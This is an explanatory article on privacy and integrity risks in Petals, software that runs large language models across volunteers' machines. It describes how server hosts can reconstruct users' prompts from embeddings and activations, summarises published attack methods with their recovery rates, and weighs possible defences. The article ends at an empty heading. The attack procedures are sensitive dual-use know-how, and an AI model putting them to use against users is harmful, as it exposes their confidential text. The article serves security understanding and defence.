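# Petals security and privacy: what volunteer servers can read and whether their outputs can be trusted

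## What a Petals user hands to other people's computers

Petals is open-source software that splits the work of running a large language model across many computers with different owners. Researchers at Yandex, HSE University, Hugging Face, the University of Washington and ENS Paris-Saclay built it as part of BigScience, the research workshop that produced the open model BLOOM. Anyone can download BLOOM, but few people own a machine that can run it. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that BLOOM needs 352 GB of memory in 16-bit precision. A consumer graphics card (GPU) may have 8 GB.

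A single GPU can run a large model such as BLOOM if the model is kept in ordinary memory and loaded onto the card a piece at a time, which is called offloading. For BLOOM, this takes at least 5.5 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). Petals took about 1.2 seconds per token when it ran BLOOM on 14 personal and university machines across Europe and North America. People pool their GPUs to get this speed, but the user's text then passes, in some numerical form, through every machine doing the work.

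Most of a language model's parameters are in a stack of transformer layers, which Petals splits among volunteers. Each layer is called a block, and BLOOM has 70 of them. A server is a volunteer's machine that holds some consecutive blocks, and the client is the program on the user's own machine. Servers that together hold a whole model form a swarm. Anyone can join the public swarm, and people who trust one another can run a separate, private swarm. The sequence of servers a client uses to run all the blocks is its chain. For BLOOM, with its weights compressed to 8 bits, a chain might be 22 servers with 8 GB GPUs or three with 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

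### The path of one token

The Petals client splits a user's prompt into tokens and looks up each one in a table stored on the user's computer. The table assigns every token a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. BLOOM has about 250,000 possible tokens, and each embedding has 14,336 numbers. The client sends the embeddings to the first server instead of the text. This does not encrypt the prompt, because anyone can download the same table and use it to match embeddings to tokens.

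The first server runs its blocks on the embeddings and produces a new list of numbers for each token. These lists, called activations or hidden states, are the input for the next server. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic algorithm in which each server returns its activations to the client, which forwards them to the next server. In practice, it is faster for each server to send them to the next server and the client at the same time. After the last block, the client multiplies the final activations by its local output table to get a probability for every possible next token, then picks one.

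The trip then repeats for each new token, because the model writes one token at a time and each depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has just produced. For each token, a block computes lists called "keys" and "values", which it uses when it processes later tokens. A newly picked token has no keys or values in any block yet, so the client looks up its embedding and sends it to the first server. The server that received the question therefore receives the answer too. Servers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens during a session, so only the new token has to travel. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200, the first server receives 699 embeddings, in order, because the client has no reason to send the last one.

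| Party | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The prompt as text; activations from every server in the chain | Embeddings of the prompt and of each generated token |
| First server | Those embeddings | Activations after its blocks |
| Middle servers | Activations from the server before | Activations after their blocks |
| Last server | Activations from the server before | Final activations, from which the client computes the next token |
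| Operator of the web chat application | The prompt and the answer as plain text | Embeddings, through a client on the operator's machine |

The host of the last server can download the same output table as the client and compute the same probabilities. If the client always takes the likeliest token, the host can work out which one it took.

The client stores every input it sends to each server. If a server drops out, the client sends that server's stored inputs to a replacement, which uses them to rebuild the missing keys and values. If the first server fails halfway through a long document, a second stranger's computer receives the embeddings of everything up to that point. The standard software needs this data only until the session closes, but the client cannot detect whether a host has modified the software to keep a copy.

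Fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a small number of extra parameters, exposes the training examples in the same way. The client keeps the extra parameters and, in the Petals paper's text classification example, computes the error itself, so the correct labels stay on the user's machine. The examples go through the chain as embeddings. If the user is training a "soft prompt", a set of learned embeddings placed before the text, the servers receive that too. The client then sends gradients, the numbers used to reduce the error, through the chain in reverse.

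The chat application in the table works differently. The Petals project describes it on GitHub as a web app with endpoints that use the Petals client, so the client runs on the operator's web server, and the user's browser sends that server ordinary text. A visitor therefore has to trust the operator with the text itself, as well as trusting the volunteers with whatever they can work out from the numbers they receive. Other developers can also build their own applications on this backend, and the operators of those applications receive their users' text too.

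### How a machine gets into the chain

Joining the public swarm takes a GPU and a few commands. According to the Petals documentation for the swarm monitor, a status service, a new server contacts the monitor before it announces itself as online, to find out whether other machines can reach it. This check tests only the connection.

The server then needs some blocks to hold, and by default the software picks them. Servers post their block numbers and their throughput, the number of tokens per second they can handle, in a directory spread over the participants' machines. For each block *i*, the newcomer adds up the throughput of the servers already holding it and calls the total *tᵢ*. If it has room for *K* blocks, it starts at

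start = arg min over *i* of sorted([*tᵢ*, *tᵢ₊₁*, …, *tᵢ₊ₖ₋₁*]), where the last index is *i* + *K* − 1.

The software compares the sorted lists by their smallest entries first and uses the next smallest to break ties. If four blocks have totals of 50, 20, 30 and 90 and a new server can hold two, it takes the second and third. This adds capacity at the worst bottleneck. Servers later repeat the calculation and move if doing so would raise the swarm's throughput by at least a set margin, which was 20% in the reported experiments.

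A host can also bypass the rule by pinning a server to a chosen range of blocks. Petals' *FAQ* (2023) describes this setting for hosts who notice that the machines serving a range are unreliable, but a curious host can use it to take the first blocks, where the embeddings arrive.

Each server reports its own throughput figure. On first start, it times some runs of 16 tokens through one block, measures its internet connection, and reports the lower of the two results. If the benchmark fails, the host can type in a number. Neither paper describes anyone else checking the figure.

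Clients use that number when they build a chain. For each candidate server, a client adds the computing time implied by the reported throughput to the network delay, which it measures by pinging the server. It then takes the path from first block to last with the smallest total. This limits what a host can gain by lying about speed, since in ordinary text generation the delay usually matters more than the throughput. A host can't fake being close to the user, though it can rent a machine near the users it is interested in. A host that holds many consecutive blocks also has an advantage, because the client then needs fewer network hops. An inflated figure could also help indirectly. Under the rule above, it makes the host's blocks look well served, so new servers choose other blocks and the host has fewer competitors.

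None of these steps checks whether a server computed its outputs honestly. The client bans a server that disconnects or returns an error, but keeps one that promptly returns made-up numbers. The 2023 design mentions checksums, which let the client and the next server confirm that they received the same activations. These would expose a server that sends different numbers to each, but not one that sends the same wrong numbers to both.

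The person typing sees very little of this. In its overview, *Petals*, Yandex Research describes hiding the routing and the connection to the public network from the end user as a convenience. The project's sample code specifies a model but no servers. A developer who copies it sends text to strangers' computers by default, and has to turn on debug logging to see their network addresses.

### What the developers warned about

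Petals' developers acknowledged from the beginning that both privacy and the reliability of outputs were problems. Borzunov and colleagues wrote in 2022 that peers serving the model's first layers "can use their inputs to recover input tokens". They advised people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up their own swarm. In an early README, the introductory file that comes with the code, the developers warned more broadly that peers serving model layers could recover both inputs and outputs or maliciously change them. They did not limit this warning to the first layers, and they wrote, "Please do not use the public swarm to process sensitive data."

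The later notice on the Petals page in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is milder. It tells users that other people will help process their data and recommends a private swarm for anything sensitive, but it no longer includes the outright request. The exposure remained, and the 2023 paper still called it "a key limitation". Someone who has read only the newer notice could easily underestimate it.

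The Petals developers expected that some servers might "return incorrect outputs instead of the actual results". A host might do this to influence other people's outputs or, if Petals ever rewarded hosts with points, to earn points without doing the computing. Broken code may also give other users incorrect results, so the developers ask contributors in the FAQ not to connect modified servers to the public swarm, though this is only a request. The two papers propose penalties for servers that return wrong results, such as a ban after a failed test or the loss of a pledge, but only as ideas for later.

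Borzunov and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that users get "the same correctness guarantees as when running locally", even on unreliable devices. By unreliable they mean machines that go offline. They checked the claim by shutting down random servers during a run and verifying that the outputs and gradients were still correct. That is good evidence that Petals recovers from crashes, but the test didn't cover servers that stay online and return false results. In their appendix on limitations, they treat such servers as an open problem and propose tests and comparisons between chains.

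### The risk to hosts

For people who lend a GPU, the question is whether strangers can take over their machine. The developers state on the Petals package page that hosting a server does not let others run custom code on it. The design is consistent with this. A client sends lists of numbers, and the server runs them through model blocks it already holds and returns the results. A user's own additions to the model run on the client, and fine-tuning never changes the weights on the server.

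Still, this assurance comes from the project itself, and it covers only what the software is designed to permit. It doesn't cover bugs, which matter because a server usually listens for incoming connections from the internet. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, found no security policy, threat model or audit file in the Petals repository. The assurance also doesn't cover users, since a host that is safe from its clients can still read everything they send.

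### The state of the project in late 2026

The Petals repository on GitHub last changed on 7 September 2024, according to a May 2026 record from Ecosyste.ms. The last tagged release, 2.2.0, is a year older, and the package index still offered a minor revision of it in November 2026. The owners have not archived the repository, and more than 10,000 GitHub users have starred it, but Ecosyste.ms lists no active maintainers. People proposed five changes to the code in the year to October 2025, and nobody merged any of them. The project's own code therefore lacks any safeguards that had not been built by September 2024, and hosts who start a server today run networking software that has gone more than two years without a fix.

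It is less clear whether the public swarm and the chat application still work. A swarm can keep serving a model on old code without a maintainer, as long as volunteers leave their machines on. The chat site could also keep running without one, and its code was still on the project's GitHub page in November 2025. If the swarm monitor is still up, readers can check it to see which models are available and who is serving which blocks.

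A small swarm would be worse for privacy as well as speed. If only one or two hosts serve a model's first blocks, every client has to go through them, so those hosts receive the embeddings of everyone's prompts.

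## Working out what a server can read from the data it receives

The host of the first server in a Petals chain can read a prompt by matching each embedding it receives to a row in the model's public embedding table. Suppose a model has only three tokens, and its table gives "fever" the embedding (0.9, 0.1), "no" (0.2, 0.7) and "yes" (0.4, 0.3). A host who receives (0.2, 0.7) and then (0.9, 0.1) knows that the user wrote "no fever". The same method works for BLOOM, whose table has 250,880 rows of 14,336 numbers and takes up about 7 GB in 16-bit precision, which an ordinary computer can search. Small rounding errors don't matter, because the host can choose the closest row.

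*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) leaves this case out of its experiments as "trivial". Servers further along the chain receive activations, which don't match any public table. Several studies from 2025 show that a few blocks of computation still don't make the text unreadable, though a reader could conclude otherwise from the privacy warnings in both Petals papers, which name only the servers that hold the first blocks.

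### Why later blocks don't hide the text

Researchers call the reconstruction of a user's text from activations "prompt inversion". It is possible partly because the model's weights are public, so a host can run any text through the earlier blocks and see the activations it produces. It also depends on how models such as BLOOM and Llama process text, since the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it.

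A host whose server starts at block 31 can recover a user's prompt one token at a time. The server receives one list of numbers for each token of the prompt. The host downloads blocks 1 to 30 and runs every token in the vocabulary through them as a one-token prompt. The token whose output matches the first list is the first token of the user's prompt. The host then runs that token followed by each possible second token, compares the results with the second list, and repeats this for each remaining token.

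A ten-token BLOOM prompt could be any of about 10⁵⁴ sequences, too many to try. The host can instead work out one token at a time, which takes at most 250,880 × 10 trials, or about 2.5 million.

The method relies on different texts producing different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost always do. A model's activations change smoothly as its weights change, so two given prompts can produce identical activations only at exceptional settings of the weights. Random starting weights have zero probability of being at such a setting, and ordinary training doesn't move them to one.

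Rounding could in principle break this result, but Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. They also found no matches after compressing the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. They then built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying promising tokens first. From the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. It took 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens, while trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. The algorithm needs the activations for every position in the prompt, which a Petals server receives.

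In practice, a host can't expect an exact match, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, therefore accepted any candidate whose activations were close enough to the ones received. They also used a language model to guess likely next tokens, which cut the search to about 100 candidates per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt took about two minutes.

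The researchers tested 1,000 prompts on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, at six depths from layer 1 to layer 26. They recovered every prompt perfectly at every depth, except at Llama's layers 21 and 26, where they recovered 99.9% and 99.7%. The few errors mostly involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. The main test used at most 50 tokens per prompt, but a smaller trial with more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

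The same search works on the model's answer, whose tokens also pass through the chain. It should be faster there, because the host can use its own copy of the model to predict which tokens were likely.

### Recovering prompts from a 65-billion-parameter model

A single good GPU can run the models in those tests, so few people would need Petals for them. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses models of 65 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2 (70B), which the Petals developers used in their own experiments.

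The attacker is honest but curious, meaning its server computes its layers correctly and passes on the right results, but keeps a copy of what it receives to analyse later. In the main test, four participants each run 20 of Llama-65B's 80 layers. The attacker comes last, so 60 layers have already processed the text before the attacker receives any data.

Trying the whole vocabulary at every position is slow in a model this big, so Qu and colleagues narrowed the candidates first. The attacker starts with random embeddings and adjusts them until they produce activations close to the ones received. A penalty keeps them near the embeddings of real tokens. For each position, the attacker then lists the ten tokens nearest to the result, plus ten that a smaller model predicts are likely to come next. The attacker runs these candidates through the 60 layers and keeps the one whose activations are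 closest to those received.

On 150 airline reviews, this method recovered 88.4% of tokens in the correct position, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It also recovered about 66% of named entities, such as people and places, exactly. In one review, flight "JP650" was recovered as "pp250" and 28 August as 8 August, but nearly everything after the first sentence matched the original word for word.

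That 66% understates how well the attack works on the kinds of documents people most want to protect. On 150 medical texts, the attack recovered 92.0% of tokens and 96.7% of named entities. On 150 texts about European Court of Human Rights cases, it recovered 90.5% and 95.7%.

The attack worked nearly as well further down the chain. With five participants, it recovered 93.2% of tokens from the reviews after 16 layers and 87.5% after 64. Qu and colleagues did not test BLOOM, but it has only 70 blocks, so most of its servers receive activations that have passed through fewer than 64. Changing the model also made little difference. With the attacker again last of four participants, the attack recovered 92.8% of tokens from Llama 2 (70B) and 88.9% from OPT-66B.

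Most of the remaining errors occurred because the shortcut left the correct token off the candidate list. The list included the correct token 89.5% of the time, and when it did, the attack chose that token 99.2% of the time. Doubling the lists from ten to 20 tokens barely helped. A host that searched the whole vocabulary would probably miss very little, judging by Thomas and colleagues' results on smaller models.

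A private fine-tuned version of a public model isn't much safer. Qu and colleagues tested models with adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to the original ones. They assumed the attacker knew the original model but not the adapters in earlier layers. The attack alternated between estimating the text and estimating the missing weights, and it recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B and about 90% from two 30-billion-parameter models.

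Long prompts can also be reconstructed. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the internal states at the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The result scored 86.88 out of 100 for matching the original tokens. The paper includes Petals servers among the possible attackers it describes.

Qu and colleagues simulated the attack rather than running it on the live Petals network. This weakens their result only slightly, because the attack uses only the public weights and the activations that a server receives in normal operation. They told the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another project that supports this kind of shared computing, about the problem 60 days before publication. They also urged developers to warn users against entering sensitive information. Their paper mentions no reply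 from either project. Petals' code has not changed since September 2024, so the paper's publication led to no fix there.

### Attackers who can't run the earlier blocks

A volunteer with an 8 GB graphics card may struggle to run 60 layers of a large model, even with plenty of time. The attacks of Luo and colleagues don't require this, because the attacker never needs the other participants' weights. The attacker runs a server and also uses the network as an ordinary client. They send known text through the chain and record the activations that reach their server, pairing each activation with the token that produced it. They then use these pairs to train a small classifier, a program that predicts the token from a single activation.

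This works because the token at a given position usually affects its activation far more than the earlier tokens do. Luo and colleagues compared two sentences that differed only in whether a dog or a cat was sitting on the floor. After the first layer, the activations were very different at the animal's position and only slightly different at later positions. Activations for the same token therefore form clusters that a classifier can learn. The classifier is applied to each position separately, so a mistake at one position doesn't affect the others, and the length of the prompt doesn't matter.

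They set up a local network modelled on Petals and tested Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 and BERT, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The results depended on what the attacker had to work with:

| What the attacker has | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Unlimited queries and text similar to the user's | Above 90% at every layer |
| Unlimited queries and a different kind of text | Above 90% in most tests, but about 81% at the end of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 on prompts containing personal details |
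| A small number of queries and no sample text | Typically above 50%, according to the paper's summary |

The last figure does not show how steeply recovery fell between early and late layers. With the smallest number of queries, the attack on Wikipedia text recovered about 90% of tokens at layer 2 of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2, but only about 13% at the last layer. Sixteen times as many queries raised recovery at the last layer to around 32%. An attacker limited to so few queries would do badly late in the chain of servers.

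But a host in the public Petals swarm has few of those limits. Sample text is easy to find, and Luo and colleagues treat unlimited queries as normal in systems like Petals. They found that about 200 examples of each token were enough to train a good classifier. Covering BLOOM's whole vocabulary would take about 50 million tokens. Borzunov and colleagues measured 179 tokens per second for large batches on their 14 scattered machines. At that speed, collecting the examples would take just over three days. This estimate is rough because nobody in these studies trained such a classifier for BLOOM, but it suggests that a patient volunteer could carry out the attack.

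According to Borzunov and colleagues, the Petals client holds only the input and output embeddings, less than 3% of BLOOM's weights, so the first server, run by a stranger, receives raw embeddings. Luo and colleagues say the client also holds a few of the model's layers, and Qu and colleagues assume that the user's machine runs the first layers. The measured results for later layers still stand, but anyone who relies on either of the last two descriptions will underestimate what the first server can read.

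### Noise, compression and shuffling

An obvious defence is to make the activations less precise before sending them. Qu and colleagues tested this on the airline reviews by having each participant either add random noise to the activations or round them to fewer bits. They measured the damage to the model's output by its perplexity, which rises as the probability another language model assigns to the text falls.

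| Defence | Tokens recovered | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Only 4-bit rounding gave much protection, cutting the recovery of named entities to under 1%, but it also ruined the output. When Luo and colleagues added stronger noise to the embeddings before any server received them, their attack's success on GPT-2 fell from above 90% to between 5% and 7%, but the model began repeating the word "The". Dong and colleagues tested rounding, noise and random deletion of values, and found no setting that stopped all their attacks without badly harming the output.

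However, the next block has to use the same numbers that the attacker sees, so if they are too distorted for an attacker to tell which token they represent, the model will probably have difficulty too.

Petals already rounds activations, but it does so to save bandwidth. Borzunov and colleagues explain that servers compress them before passing them on, which halves the data with no noticeable effect on the generated text. The compressed activations keep almost everything the model needs, including the information that identifies the tokens. The rounding also involves no secret, so a host can apply it to each candidate before comparing it with the data received. The 8-bit rounding in the table is a different method that damaged the text much more, yet the attack still recovered 78.9% of tokens, so Petals' compression probably hides less than the 8-bit rounding did.

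Other researchers have proposed shuffling the activations into a secret order. Thomas and colleagues showed that their attack breaks three published schemes of this kind. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the same group suggests dividing a prompt's positions among several parties instead, so that none receives the whole sequence. In Petals, however, each server receives every position.

A more recent attack targets stored keys and values that have been disguised. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes how an attacker can send a known text of 2,048 tokens to work out the disguise, then identify the tokens in other people's prompts. A language model helps put them back in order. The attack identified every token in 602 prompts. Changing the secret settings reduced the share of tokens identified to 0.4%, but only until the attacker sent another known text. Neither Petals paper describes disguising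 the keys and values that its servers store.

### What fine-tuning exposes

Fine-tuning can expose far more text than a conversation, because a training set may contain thousands of records and the host of the first server can look up every token in them. In text classification, the labels stay with the user, but the gradients depend on them and might reveal something about them, which none of these studies tested. If the user is training the model to write text, the examples are also the correct answers, so there are no separate labels to keep private. The host of the first server could also copy and reuse any soft prompt the user is training. Hosts of later servers don't receive the soft prompt directly, so they don't know everything that came before a token, which makes it harder to test candidates. The results with unknown adapters suggest that this would slow an attacker down, but relying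 on it to protect the training data would be unwise.

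## Keeping sensitive text away from untrusted servers

A Petals user can keep sensitive text from strangers by leaving it out of the prompt, restricting the client to servers run by people they trust, using a private swarm, or running a model on one machine.

### Leaving the sensitive text out

This option is free and works well for text that is already public. The fine-tuning examples in Petals' *Releases* include SST-2, a published collection of sentences from film reviews. A volunteer who reconstructed these sentences would learn only that someone was working on them. In a later README, Petals' developers describe the public swarm as designed for research and academic use, much of which uses published data.

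Documents that mix public and private details are harder to protect. A user can replace names with placeholders before sending the text and restore them in the answer, doing both on their own machine. But a rare illness, a small town and an admission date may still identify a patient. Sometimes the question is more sensitive than the document. For example, a company that asks which parts of a rival's public accounts would complicate a takeover reveals that it is considering one.

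### Restricting the client to trusted servers

Version 1.1.3 of Petals added a client option called `allowed_servers`, which limits the client to the servers on a list. The user supplies their peer IDs when loading the model:

```python
model = AutoDistributedModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    model_name,
    allowed_servers=["FIRST_PEER_ID", "SECOND_PEER_ID"])
```

A peer ID is essentially the server's public key. The host keeps the matching private key in a file specified by the `--identity_path` setting. Petals' *Launch your own swarm* (2023) explains that a server without this setting gets a new identity every time it starts. If a trusted host forgets the setting, the server's new ID won't be on anyone's list of trusted servers after the next restart.

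Users should get these IDs directly from the hosts. The public swarm monitor can show a contributor's name beside a server, but the host enters that name, and the release notes don't mention any check on it. A second option, `blocked_servers`, excludes particular servers, but it does little for privacy because a blocked host can restart under a new identity and the client can still use any other stranger's server.

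The trusted servers must together hold every block of the model, which means all 70 for BLOOM. A server can recover most of a prompt even after 60 layers, so it isn't enough for a user to host only the first blocks, the ones the developers warn about, and leave the rest to strangers.

Petals' load balancing can also leave a trusted group without some of the model's blocks. Servers choose their blocks according to the throughput of the whole swarm, including strangers' machines. Suppose several strangers' servers hold blocks 40 to 49, but only one trusted server does. If the swarm is short of capacity elsewhere, the trusted server may move there, leaving the trusted group without those ten blocks. The host can prevent this by pinning the server with `--block_indices 40:50`, since the range excludes its last number, according to the Petals FAQ.

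A server behind a firewall receives requests through another peer, called a relay. Any server with a public internet address can act as a relay, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, so a stranger's machine may carry traffic between a client and a trusted server. Petals uses the libp2p networking library, which normally encrypts this traffic from end to end, so the relay's operator should see who is communicating but not what they send. The host of a trusted server can avoid relays by opening a port in the firewall, and can confirm that this worked by checking that the monitor lists the server as "Direct".

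It's worth testing the list with a harmless prompt before sending anything private. With debug logging on, the user can compare the network addresses in the log with those of the trusted hosts. They can then shut down a trusted server that holds blocks no other trusted server has. If the client still produces an answer, it is using a server that isn't on the list. Setting `max_retries` makes the client stop with an error instead of retrying forever.

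Like a private swarm, a trusted group needs enough hardware to run the whole model, but its servers also process strangers' requests. The list is therefore most useful to groups that want to share spare capacity with the public.

### Running a private swarm

A private swarm has its own directory of servers, separate from the public one. A group with reliable GPU machines can set one up as follows:

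1. Start the first server with `--new_swarm`, a fixed listening address (`--host_maddrs`) and an identity file (`--identity_path`). Its log shows the full address that other machines need.
2. Start each of the other servers with `--initial_peers` followed by that address.
3. Set `initial_peers` to the same address when loading the model in the client.
4. Run a private copy of the swarm monitor with the address in its `config.py` file. Check that at least one server holds each block, then send a test prompt.

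If the GPU machines may shut down without notice, the Petals guide recommends keeping a few machines without GPUs online as the initial peers. New servers can join as long as one of these is running.

The most dangerous mistake is leaving out the private swarm's address, because the client then connects to the public swarm by default and may work normally while strangers' servers process the text. A group's own chat page also connects to the public swarm unless someone adds the private address to its settings. Petals developers fixed a related problem on the server side, where an unset variable could leave `--initial_peers` empty. The server software now rejects an empty value and requires `--new_swarm` instead.

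The guide has no step for setting a password or approving new members, so following it does not keep out a stranger who knows the address of a running peer. An outsider could pin a server to the first blocks and wait for prompts to arrive. Groups with sensitive data should keep the swarm on a local network or a virtual private network (VPN), which restricts access to approved machines. They should also set `allowed_servers` in every client, in case an outsider joins anyway.

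The guide doesn't mention encryption either. Libp2p's usual encryption should stop someone on the network path from reading the data, but a group with strict legal duties should confirm that it is on or use an encrypted VPN. Encryption in transit doesn't hide the data from the hosts, whose machines have to decrypt it to run the model.

The members of a private swarm can therefore read one another's text, so they need permission to see it as well as being honest. In an early README, *Easy way to run 100B+ language models without high-end GPUs*, the Petals developers specify people and institutions "who are authorized to process this data". Borzunov and colleagues give the example of several labs or small companies that already have access to the same private dataset. A private swarm wouldn't help a hospital that wants to borrow a university's GPUs without showing it any patient records. If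 the group rents its GPUs, it also has to trust the cloud provider. Even trusted members can return wrong results by accident.

According to the guide, BLOOM needs about 200 GB of combined GPU memory with 8-bit weights. The Petals FAQ allows 3 GiB for each block, plus 2–3 GiB of working space on each card. A 24 GB card can therefore hold about seven blocks, and ten cards can hold all 70 of BLOOM's blocks. Borzunov and colleagues tested BLOOM on ten 24 GB RTX 3090 cards. On a fast local network, one user got 1.65 tokens per second, and ten simultaneous users got 1.17 each.

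Llama 2 (70B) needs much less memory, about 35 GB with 4-bit weights, so it fits on three 16 GB T4 cards, which are modest data-centre GPUs. The speeds below come from the same tests, and the times are calculated from those speeds.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Time for a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three T4 servers, fast local network, one user | 2.29 | 1 min 27 s |
| Three T4 servers, fast local network, three users at once | 2.02 each | 1 min 39 s |
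| Three T4 servers, 100 ms network delay, one user | 1.57 | 2 min 7 s |
| One GPU with offloading | 0.139 | 24 min |

Three colleagues who each own one of these cards would therefore get answers about 15 times faster by pooling the cards than by working separately, even if all three used the model at once. If they worked in different cities, network delay would reduce the speedup.

### Running a model on one machine

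A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer sends no text to any server. Offloading lets even a large model run this way on a single GPU. It takes 24 minutes per answer, which is too slow for conversation, though someone could leave a few questions running overnight.

Offloading is much better at reading text in bulk than at generating it. Borzunov and colleagues also measured Llama 2 on batches of 64 texts, each 128 tokens long, without generating answers. Offloading processed 139.9 tokens per second, while the three T4 servers processed 155.1 on a fast local network and 128.7 with a 100 ms delay. Someone who wants to classify thousands of confidential documents would gain almost no speed from a swarm, and could avoid the privacy problem by processing them on one machine.

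People who own several GPUs may do better to put them in one computer. BLOOM ran at 2.46 tokens per second on three 80 GB GPUs in one machine, and at 1.71 when Petals connected three servers with one such GPU each. A smaller model that fits on a single GPU is even simpler to run, but its answers may be worse. The computer also needs ordinary protection, since malware or a carelessly stored log can expose the text even when Petals isn't used.

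Another program, EXO, connects a person's own computers and phones over a local network. The undated personal notes *EXO & Swarm Inference* report 3–5 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model over good Wi-Fi, and less than one over a congested older network. The notes describe the public Petals swarm as slower and less private than EXO, but useful for models too large for one household's devices.

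### Hiding text from the servers that process it

Borzunov and colleagues suggested secure multi-party computation and privacy-preserving hardware as future remedies. The Petals release notes list neither.

In secure multi-party computation, the client splits each number into shares and sends them to different hosts. Suppose an activation is 7 and the model multiplies it by a public weight of 3. The client sends 12 to one host and −5 to another. The hosts return 36 and −15, and the client adds these to get 21. In real schemes the shares look random, so neither host can learn anything from its own.

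A transformer also has to multiply hidden numbers by one another and apply functions that can't be computed on each share separately. The hosts must exchange messages at each of these steps, which takes a long time. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong, Wen-jie Lu and colleagues needed about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours, and the model is only a tenth the size of Llama 2 (70B). *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, from the company Ritual, discusses the difficulty of scaling the method to modern models.

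Like the scheme from Thomas and colleagues that divides a prompt among several parties, multi-party computation protects the text only if the hosts don't combine what they receive. That would be difficult to ensure in the public swarm, because one person can run several servers under different identities, and a client might unknowingly send both of its shares to that person.

Privacy-preserving hardware keeps the running program and its data in a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't normally read. Before sending anything, the client checks a signed statement from the chip about what software is running, then encrypts its data so that only this software can read it. The model works on unencrypted data inside the protected area, so the protection slows it only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model requests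 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

The user still has to trust the chip maker and the protected software. They also have to trust that an anonymous volunteer with the machine at home can't break into the chip, which is a lot to assume. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which every volunteer has. Every server in a chain would also need this protection, and consumer gaming cards such as the RTX 3090 don't offer it.

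Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without having the key, so the user wouldn't need to trust the host with the text or rely on several hosts staying independent. But each calculation takes far more work than it does on ordinary numbers, and functions that are simple for a normal program need approximations that take a lot of computation. This makes it a poor fit for volunteers' GPUs, which already take about a second per token.

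### Choosing between the public swarm and a commercial API

When news of Petals reached forums in July 2023, readers asked how it handled privacy across so many machines and what users could see of one another's requests. A user who runs only a client sees nobody else's text, but one who also runs a server may see a great deal of it.

The usual alternative is a commercial API, a service that lets a program send text to a model on a company's computers. This isn't private either, because the company receives the text directly and doesn't have to reconstruct it, and a breach there could expose many customers at once. But the customer knows which company has the text and can agree terms with it on how long it keeps the data, which staff can read it and whether it may train models on it. If the company breaks those terms, the customer can hold it responsible. A user of the public swarm has no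 contract with the volunteers, who may change from day to day.

For a confidential document, an API with suitable terms is a better choice than the public swarm. The choice between an API and a private swarm is closer. A private swarm on an organisation's own machines keeps the text inside the organisation, but the organisation has to secure software that has had no fixes since September 2024. An API customer can leave that work to the provider.

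Borzunov and colleagues recommended Petals over APIs because it lets researchers inspect a model's internal states and change how it runs, and because API prices put some projects out of reach. Researchers working with published text can get these benefits from the public swarm with little risk to anyone's privacy.

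## Checking whether the answers are correct

The Petals client detects when a server disappears, but not when one returns the wrong numbers. The developers proposed several ways to catch such servers, but Petals' papers and FAQ describe these only as plans, so users who need a correct answer have to check it themselves. Researchers have since tested better methods on other systems.

### Lost servers and wrong answers

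Borzunov and colleagues tested Petals' method of replacing failed servers on a small BLOOM model split into four stages, with a 1% chance of failure at every transfer. On 1,024-token sequences, it still ran about two steps per second, while a standard method that restarted after each failure did not finish within an hour.

This protection doesn't cover wrong numbers, so the 2023 paper's promise of the same correctness as a local run holds only if every server computes honestly. According to the appendix, even the proposed tests would leave "a chance of receiving wrong outputs".

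The host of the last server has the most direct control over the answer. The client picks each token from the final activations, so this host can send numbers that make almost any token the most likely. A host elsewhere in the chain could save computation by skipping a few blocks and passing the input on unchanged. Each block only adds a correction to its input, so the text might still read well.

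One bad reply also affects the rest of the session. Later blocks compute keys and values from the wrong activations and reuse them for every token that follows. If one of those servers drops out, the client uses the same bad inputs to rebuild the keys and values on its replacement.

Checksums, which are short codes computed from the numbers, can't show whether a server calculated correctly. If a server should return 21 but sends 40 to both the client and the next server, the checksums of the two copies still match. Someone has to repeat the calculation to find the error. Matching checksums do show that the client stored the same numbers the next server received, which would make the client's copy useful evidence in a later check.

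### Wrong gradients and broken servers

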